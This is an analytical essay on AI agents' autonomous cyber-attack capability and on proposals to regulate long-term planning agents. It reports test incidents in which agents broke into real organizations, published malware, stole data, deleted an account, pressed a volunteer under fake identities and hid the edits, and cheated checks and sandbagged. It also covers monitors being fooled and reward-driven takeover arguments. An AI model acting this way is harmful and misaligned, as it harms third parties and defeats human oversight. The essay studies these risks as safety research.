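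### A network that takes 32 steps to capture

A simulated attack makes it easier to see what a model can do when people don't approve each stage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers planted weaknesses that allow a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

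A step is a stage of the attack that the designers defined in advance, and an agent may need many commands to complete one. According to The Decoder, AISI's chart also marks nine milestones along the chain. The score is the average number of steps completed over several runs. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, or about three million for each of the 32 steps, although much of that total is probably the same history resent with every call.

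| Model | Runs and token limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 runs each to 10 million | No takeovers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 runs each to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | No takeovers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs to 100 million | 16 steps on average, no takeovers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 runs to 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 takeovers |
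| GPT-5.5 | 10 runs to 100 million | 3 takeovers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 runs to 100 million | 6 takeovers |

The last two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

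The choice of model clearly mattered. Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview both had a limit of 100 million tokens, but only Mythos Preview ever finished. Larger budgets also helped, especially with recent models. GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Among AISI's shorter tasks, six would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them with 2.5 million tokens, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

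The improvement from three takeovers to six is, by itself, weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The formula for compounding errors gives a rough idea of how reliable these agents have to be. Three takeovers in ten attempts imply

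p<sup>32</sup> = 0.3,

so p, the accuracy per step, is about 96.3%. Six in ten imply 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points per step would be enough to double the number of takeovers.

But the failed runs don't fit the formula very well. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, a run that fails should complete about 12 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten runs. The three takeovers account for 96 of those, so the seven failures averaged about 18. Seven runs are too few to be sure, but this suggests that agents get stuck at particular hard steps more than they fail at random.

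An agent might get stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2, for instance, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from its data which explanation is right. Completing the 32 steps therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack without human help, but not how much of the attack it planned ahead.

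The network is also easier to attack than many real ones. The agent starts with access to it, the network has no defenders or common security software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

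On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026), apparently about the same case, reported that OpenAI's agent had spent days hacking a company and that OpenAI had not noticed for a week.

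The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August and published a longer assessment in September.

In all four cases, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner, the security company Irregular, had left them connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems they could attack. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

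| Model | Actions in the run | How the outside attack began | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Chose its plan by action 69 | Published malicious software after action 1,395 |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Lost its intended target by action 486 | Began breaking into outside systems at action 772, stopped at 1,238 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Found a real company at about action 1,816 | Had downloaded all the users' email addresses by action 1,861 |

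Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get an account there. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

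Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded data about its users and deleted an account. The same thing happened in four runs, although Anthropic studied only the most aggressive one in depth.

The test environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for the missing machine, attacked neighboring systems and got into one of them. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

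In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

### Evidence that the models discounted

Mythos 5 considered that PyPI might be real. At action 82 it reasoned that uploading malicious software to the real site would be an unacceptable attack on real people's systems, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It never systematically tested whether it was in one. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

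Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized the evidence by showing each result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, which identified 31% of the evidence as real while investigating the question, compared with 66% when copies saw the items separately.

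Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan and saw stronger signs of a real system, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. When told directly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

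Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. In replays, adding evidence that the company was an established business changed its behavior little. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced how often the model acted against the target from 69% to 23%, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

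Anthropic classes these behaviors as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even though this could cause harm. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning about being in a simulation. The assessment found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

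Anthropic assessed its own models, using methods with known weaknesses. AI graders classified most of the results, and the replays kept the model's earlier misconduct in its history, which may have encouraged further misconduct. METR has begun an independent investigation.

The incidents also complicate the case for supervising models by reading their reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted the model's statements about a simulation. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions, results and instructions, it flagged about half.

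### What the long history did

The length of these runs probably made the models' judgment worse. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%. After the first compaction, at about action 870, it fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second compaction, at about action 1,690, it jumped to around 40%.

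Anthropic doesn't explain these jumps. The first summary may have included the conclusion that everything was simulated but left out the evidence against it, and the second may have contained a weaker version of that conclusion. If so, compaction can change how an agent understands its situation, as well as which instructions it remembers.

The model's own recent actions also weakened the effect of new instructions. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task didn't name. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The reminder was still in the context window, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Similarly, models in the running-sum test made more errors after a history full of errors.

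Some of the persistence came from the setup. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, but its harness prevented it.

Training also made a large difference. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the newer, more capable Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Anthropic had left some training on respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. The percentages are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models correctly identified the exercise as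 a simulation. Still, the more capable model behaved harmfully less often, so greater ability can't explain Mythos 5's higher rate.

A simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion. Anthropic made every step technically easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests attacked the company in 38% of runs.

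### Notes left for later agents

AISI had a separate incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

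In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept the code. When someone questioned this publicly, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The edits look like concealment, which Anthropic did not find in its own four cases.

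One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what the first agent had left behind. This gave the agents a form of long-term memory that no harness had provided. Clearing an agent's context between runs can't prevent this if the agent can write somewhere that later agents can read.

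AISI attributes the behavior mainly to the agents' persistence with a very hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary.

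### Which attacks needed long planning

Opus 4.7 took a real company's data and deleted an account within about 100 actions of discovering that the company existed. The harm was serious because data theft is irreversible, yet the attack used only basic techniques. This is strong evidence against the claim that serious harm requires long plans.

The attack didn't depend on a long plan, though the agent's persistence made the harm more likely. Someone defending the claim could point out that the agent had already taken 1,800 actions, and that it would probably never have found the company if it had given up after an hour. But those actions were failed attempts on a different target. The real company had been reachable from the start, and the agent took a short route to the harm when it came across one.

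The Mythos 5 attack depended on persistence, since the model needed more than 1,300 actions to get from its decision to the published package. But the plan was simple, and each obstacle largely determined what to try next. An agent can work this way for hours without foreseeing any of the obstacles.

The espionage campaign required long planning, but people and their software did much of it. They chose the targets, controlled the stages and kept the records, while Claude worked for a few hours at a time between approvals. Agents that couldn't plan beyond a few hours might still have been useful to these spies, so a rule that restricted only models that can plan over much longer periods could leave similar campaigns possible.

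Of these cases, AISI's simulated network comes closest to showing a long attack that a model planned itself, because nobody approved the attack's stages or told the model the route. Even there, completing one step may reveal the next, just as the compiler-writing agents learned from failing tests what to fix. An agent that always takes the next obvious step could get a long way in a network without defenders.

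A defended network would be a better test of long planning, because the obvious next step might set off an alarm that later ruins the attack. An attacker would have to choose each action partly for its effect on later ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded at every separate network-attack challenge, but not against fully hardened targets. On challenges that test evading defenses, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

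## The proposal to forbid long-term planning agents, and the thresholds now in use

The best-known proposal to restrict AI systems because they plan is older than all of these attacks. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made it in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). Michael Cohen is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group was worried about future agents that plan over long periods far better than people do and have a reason to escape human control.

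### What the ban would cover

The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. A program that finishes a long job doesn't count unless its developers designed it to plan this way. Cohen's main example is long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which training rewards an agent for results that come long after the actions that caused them.

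Under the proposal in the article's summary, governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to a database abstract, the proposal also includes mandatory reporting and controls on production.

The hard part is defining "sufficiently capable". In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. One crude proxy is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Cohen gave no firm figure, suggesting 10 to the power of twenty-something, or perhaps thirty-something. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), the IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami also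 notes that the *Science* article never specifies how many resources are enough.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and relax the ban once researchers could show that a given design was safe. He acknowledged that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful, and that a ban would stop some of them. He argues for the ban because, in his view, nobody yet knows how to tell these agents from the dangerous ones.

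### The argument from reward

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and every evening a manager enters a reward between 0 and 1 into a computer. The agent can earn a high reward by running the warehouse well. It could also take over the computer and keep the manager away from it.

Which course earns more depends on how far ahead the agent counts its rewards. Let the manager's average reward be 0.9. Let a takeover cost the agent 100 days without reward and succeed with probability 0.95, after which the agent gives itself 1 every day. If the takeover fails, the agent gets nothing more. Over H days, honest work earns 0.9H and a takeover earns 0.95(H − 100) on average, so the takeover is better when

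0.95(H − 100) > 0.9H, which means H > 1,900.

An agent that looks ten years ahead stops working and attempts a takeover, while one that looks only one year ahead keeps working. If the manager becomes stingy and the average reward falls to 0.5, a horizon of about 211 days is enough to make the takeover worthwhile. The article makes the same point without numbers, arguing that withholding reward from an advanced agent gives it a strong incentive to remove people from the process. But at the original average of 0.9, no horizon is long enough if the takeover has at most a 90% chance of success, so the danger in this argument depends on the agent's ability to win as well as its long horizon.

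Cohen argues that after the takeover, the agent's remaining risk is that someone might interrupt its reward. That risk never falls to zero, and using more energy can always reduce it a little further. Cohen therefore thinks such an agent would take over human infrastructure and probably cause human extinction as a side effect.

Cohen has also proposed a design that avoids this incentive. The agent works with one person in a sealed room and aims to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. It may accurately predict how its advice will affect the world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen admits the design would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

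### Why tests might not settle the matter

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a page from CHAI, the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a research fellow, describes a dilemma in testing such an agent. Testers can't find out whether it would escape without giving it an opportunity, and it might succeed.

Researchers could instead offer an agent a fake opportunity to misbehave. Cohen expects this to work until an agent recognizes the trick and behaves well to be released. By then, researchers might have years of successful tests on the best agents of the day, but those results would not apply to an agent that could tell it was being tested.

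Evidence since 2024 supports part of Cohen's argument. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt stated that a benchmark was measuring its behavior. Claude Mythos 5, however, attacked real systems partly because it had concluded that they were simulated, so suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. Tests have also revealed plenty of misconduct in agents too weak to take over. Cohen's dilemma is strongest for an agent that can recognize a test, tries to pass it and could escape if the situation were real, but testing is still very useful for weaker agents.

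### How well today's agents fit the argument

In the 2024 interview, Cohen called language models an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners, because developers trained them on human ratings, but weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Cohen considers imitation much safer, since a perfect imitator of people would pursue a goal only about as competently as people do.

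Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and they reward agents for completing whole programming tasks. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, this training rewards agents for being very aggressive about solving a problem, or more precisely, about convincing the evaluator that they have solved it. The video discusses METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

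The table compares these agents with the premises of Cohen's argument. Most of the premises come from an earlier paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The long horizon is part of the 2024 definition.

| Premise | Language-model agents in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do | Often true in programming, much less so in strategy |
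| It gathers information when the benefit exceeds the cost | Unreliable: Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its targets were real |
| It doesn't rule out that interfering with its reward would pay | True on a small scale: one agent, asked to speed up a program, disabled the stopwatch |
| It can experiment with its reward cheaply | Often true in training, but an agent in ordinary use usually receives no reward |
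| It prefers plans for their results over a long horizon | True for tasks of hours or days, with little evidence of goals that last for years |
| It could succeed in taking control | False in early 2026, on METR's evidence |

Today's agents are closer to Cohen's description than those of 2024 were, but they still don't match it. The fifth premise is the hardest to judge, because the definition doesn't specify how long "long" is. The best coding agents may already qualify if a week is enough, but probably not if it means years, since the reward in training normally ends with the task. Hägele and colleagues found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that failures become less consistent over longer runs, which is another reason to doubt that these agents steadily maximize anything.

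### Carlsmith's narrower conditions

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already described a narrower category of systems. These systems make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model of the world represents fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people.

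A chess program plans moves better than any person, but it models only the board. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi carried out a plan of a million moves, also without a model of power. Carlsmith's conditions exclude both systems, however long their plans are.

Leading agents now meet the planning condition and come close to advanced capability in parts of software and hacking. Strategic awareness is harder to assess. In the simulated shop, Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies, so its planning represented a form of power over another agent, though an agent can know that power is useful without being good at getting it.

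Carlsmith has also considered how an agent might come to have long-term goals. In training, an episode is the stretch of activity over which the agent's reward is added up. Carlsmith thinks that using long episodes affects the chance that a model will care about what happens after the episode ends, as does trying to use short episodes to produce a model that pursues long-term goals. If so, developers who train agents on ever longer tasks may be bringing them closer to Cohen's category, even if nobody intends it.

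### Is the world too unpredictable for long plans?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the main objection to this line of thought in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over...* (2022). They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubted that it would gain a similar advantage in long-term strategy.

Barak and Edelman argue that a powerful AI with long-term goals could take over only if AIs without such goals were much weaker in several important fields. Otherwise, people could oppose it with equally good AI engineers, hackers and advisers. They compare two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI staff, and see no strong reason to expect the first to win.

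Their main reason is that events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. A sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days far better than a simple rule does, but for a date months away it does little better than the seasonal average. If politics and business behave like this, a plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves will fail however clever the planner is.

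As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men at military enlistment. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged 1.2. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to long-term leadership, chief executives would come from the very top of the range.

I find this the weakest part of the essay. Companies choose leaders for connections, experience and charm as well as intelligence, which pulls the average down even if intelligence helps at every level. The scores also come from a narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what a much larger advantage would do.

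Their argument about training has held up better. Small risks compound, as in the running-sum test. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches a reward 100 steps away 37% of the time, but a reward 1,000 steps away only about 0.004% of the time. An agent learning by trial and error would almost never complete the longer task. Programming partly avoids this problem because tests give feedback along the way and developers can restart a failed attempt, advantages that a company's ten-year strategy lacks.

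METR's findings fit this prediction. Its report describes agents as much weaker at tasks where they can't improve through many small attempts with quick feedback. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made no money in any of its four runs.

But METR also found that agents made errors of judgment that competent people probably would have avoided. If people do better than agents at these tasks, the world is predictable enough for skill to make a difference, and agents could still improve. Their current weakness may come from how developers train them, which can change.

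Barak and Edelman count writing software to a specification as a short-term goal, and reserve "long-term" for goals on the scale of world domination or a country's growth over a generation. A 40-hour programming task is short by that standard, so the rapid growth in METR's time horizons doesn't refute their essay either. One reader objected that the line isn't so clear, because scientists also work on long research programs whose value is uncertain. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

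### Three replies

Some critics reply that training on short tasks can produce long-term aims. Barak and Edelman consider this unlikely unless the long-term aim is related to what the training rewards. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now in order to collect easy rewards later. They argue that it wouldn't learn to do this if training rewarded each task separately.

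The critics describe a different route. Suppose a company rewards an agent for software that gets few complaints in its first hour. Some versions of the agent will write good software, and others will hide the complaints. Months later, the company discovers the cheating and trains against it. That may teach the agent to stop cheating, or to cheat only in ways the company won't discover even months later. In the second case, the company has trained an agent with goals for the distant future, although every task was short. A model might also acquire some long-term goal by accident, then perform well in training so that training won't change the goal.

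Defenders of the essay answer that agents would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly. They say some of it would surely be discovered, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Critics doubt that companies would fix the cause, since training away the visible failures is cheaper.

Models have already deceived the systems that check them, as the critics predicted. 80,000 Hours describes one model that tricked a checking program and designed the exploit to erase itself afterwards. Another model found the answer key and deliberately submitted a slightly worse answer, because a perfect one might have looked suspicious. The critics also predict that agents will seek long-term power, but METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes the same research, that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain it.

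Another reply is that wealth and technology don't behave like the weather. Weather forecasts get worse further into the future because the atmosphere keeps returning to its usual range, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries. We can safely predict that money and computers will still be useful in 20 years, even though nobody can predict which companies will matter then. An agent could therefore plan to gather money and computers without foreseeing how it will use them.

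This is a good answer to the claim that long-term goals are useless in a chaotic world. But it doesn't show that AI would pursue such goals better than people, because "gather resources" is a simple strategy that people already follow. An AI's advantage would have to come from carrying it out faster, more cheaply or on a larger scale.

The reply I find most convincing is that a very capable agent might not need an elaborate plan. If AI becomes much better than people at hacking, as Barak and Edelman expect, an agent might plan only to break into many computers, copy itself onto them and continue from there. Unpredictability is little protection against a plan with so few steps. This also weakens the case for a law based on long planning, since an agent could be dangerous without being good at it.

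Barak and Edelman's best defense is that people would have short-term AI tools too. They suggest using these tools to write provably secure software, for example. How well this works depends on whether the tools are trustworthy. AI companies mostly monitor their models with their own models, so a monitor could have the same flaw as the model it checks. Companies can test for this by inserting invented examples of misconduct and seeing whether the monitor flags them, but 80,000 Hours reports that they weren't yet doing so at scale in May 2026.

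### Where laws and companies draw the line

No major law or company framework has adopted the proposed ban. The EU's AI Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which brings duties such as providing technical documentation. Osogami gives a common rule of thumb for estimating the number:

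operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the model is above the threshold. The formula contains nothing about planning. Nor does it count the computation a model uses when it reasons at length before acting, which is now a large part of what makes agents capable.

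Planning appears in AI companies' own safety frameworks and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Document | Role of long planning |
| --- | --- |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | One of many capabilities that developers consider when they look for serious risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Long-range autonomy" is a subject for research, with no threshold that triggers safeguards |
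| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | No planning threshold, but one for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | A checkpoint at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours |

The companies revise these frameworks often, and later versions may draw the lines differently.

Google DeepMind's threshold resembles Carlsmith's conditions more than Cohen's. A model reaches it when it has enough awareness of its situation, and enough ability to avoid oversight, that the company can't rule out a loss of control. Anthropic's checkpoint came closest to a line based on task length, but it required closer testing of models that reached it and did not forbid them. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, had probably passed the checkpoint by February 2026.

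### Counting actions instead

Osogami proposes regulating how long an agent may act without human intervention. He reasons that developers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon, and that a short series of the remaining actions is probably safe too. But he argues that nobody can be confident that a series of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has optimized it for a goal.

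In its simplest form, his rule would let an agent take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. After T actions, the agent would have to finish, stop or consult a person. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit could differ between an agent that writes documents and one that controls machinery.

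An inspector can count actions without knowing what the agent was designed for or what goal it pursues, which is an advantage over Cohen's definition. The inspector also doesn't need a complete description of the world, which earlier methods for limiting an agent's impact require. Osogami also considers limiting the computation an agent uses while running, but finds this hard to define. Agents can save results and reuse them later, several copies can work in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning may eventually do in one step what once took a long search.

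The evidence the rule requires would be hard to get. If agents complete N runs without a catastrophe, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of one is below about 3/N per run. Ruling out a risk of one in a million per run takes about three million such runs, all under conditions like those the agents will work in.

A limit on actions would have helped in some of the 2026 break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions, so a limit of 1,000 would have ended that run before then. The same limit would not have protected Summer Yue's inbox, which took only a few commands to damage. A rule that makes the agent check with a person offers no protection when that person wants the harm. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 already approved each stage of their attacks.

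Counting actions is also harder than it sounds. An agent can write one script that performs a thousand operations, and a regulator has to decide whether to count this as one action or a thousand. When several agents cooperate, Osogami would count their actions together. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Something close to this happened when one of AISI's test agents left messages on GitHub and later agents used them.

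### Could company agents operate without permission?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. These companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them to the public, often with wide access to company systems.

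The assessment covered the four companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR ran its own tests on their internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. It also received private information about how each company used and monitored its agents. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model to test its monitoring.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

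The motive didn't require a long-term goal. Agents often face limits on computing resources, and extra resources help them finish their tasks. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model through an account, but the account had no credit left. It noted that the scoring program checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that instead. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

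The reassuring half of the conclusion depended partly on agents' weaknesses. Agents could complete some software projects that take people days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. METR's researcher at Anthropic wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

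These weaknesses matter because a hidden deployment has to survive for a long time. According to 80,000 Hours, agents would have to keep their access, coordinate with their copies and leave consistent records, and one oversight could expose them. For hidden deployments, this supports the claim that danger requires long planning. But the required ability is narrower than a long time horizon, since the same agents already did well on long programming tasks.

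METR's conclusion also depended on supervision. For hard problems, even the companies' most capable models had to write out any long chain of reasoning in ordinary language. The researcher playing a hostile model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

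The report is unusually well informed, but it isn't fully independent. Each company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information, and could remove that information from the published version. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

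The findings also describe models from early 2026. METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. At least one of the limits it relied on has since weakened. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can solve some maths problems without writing down any reasoning, including some that take a person about half an hour.
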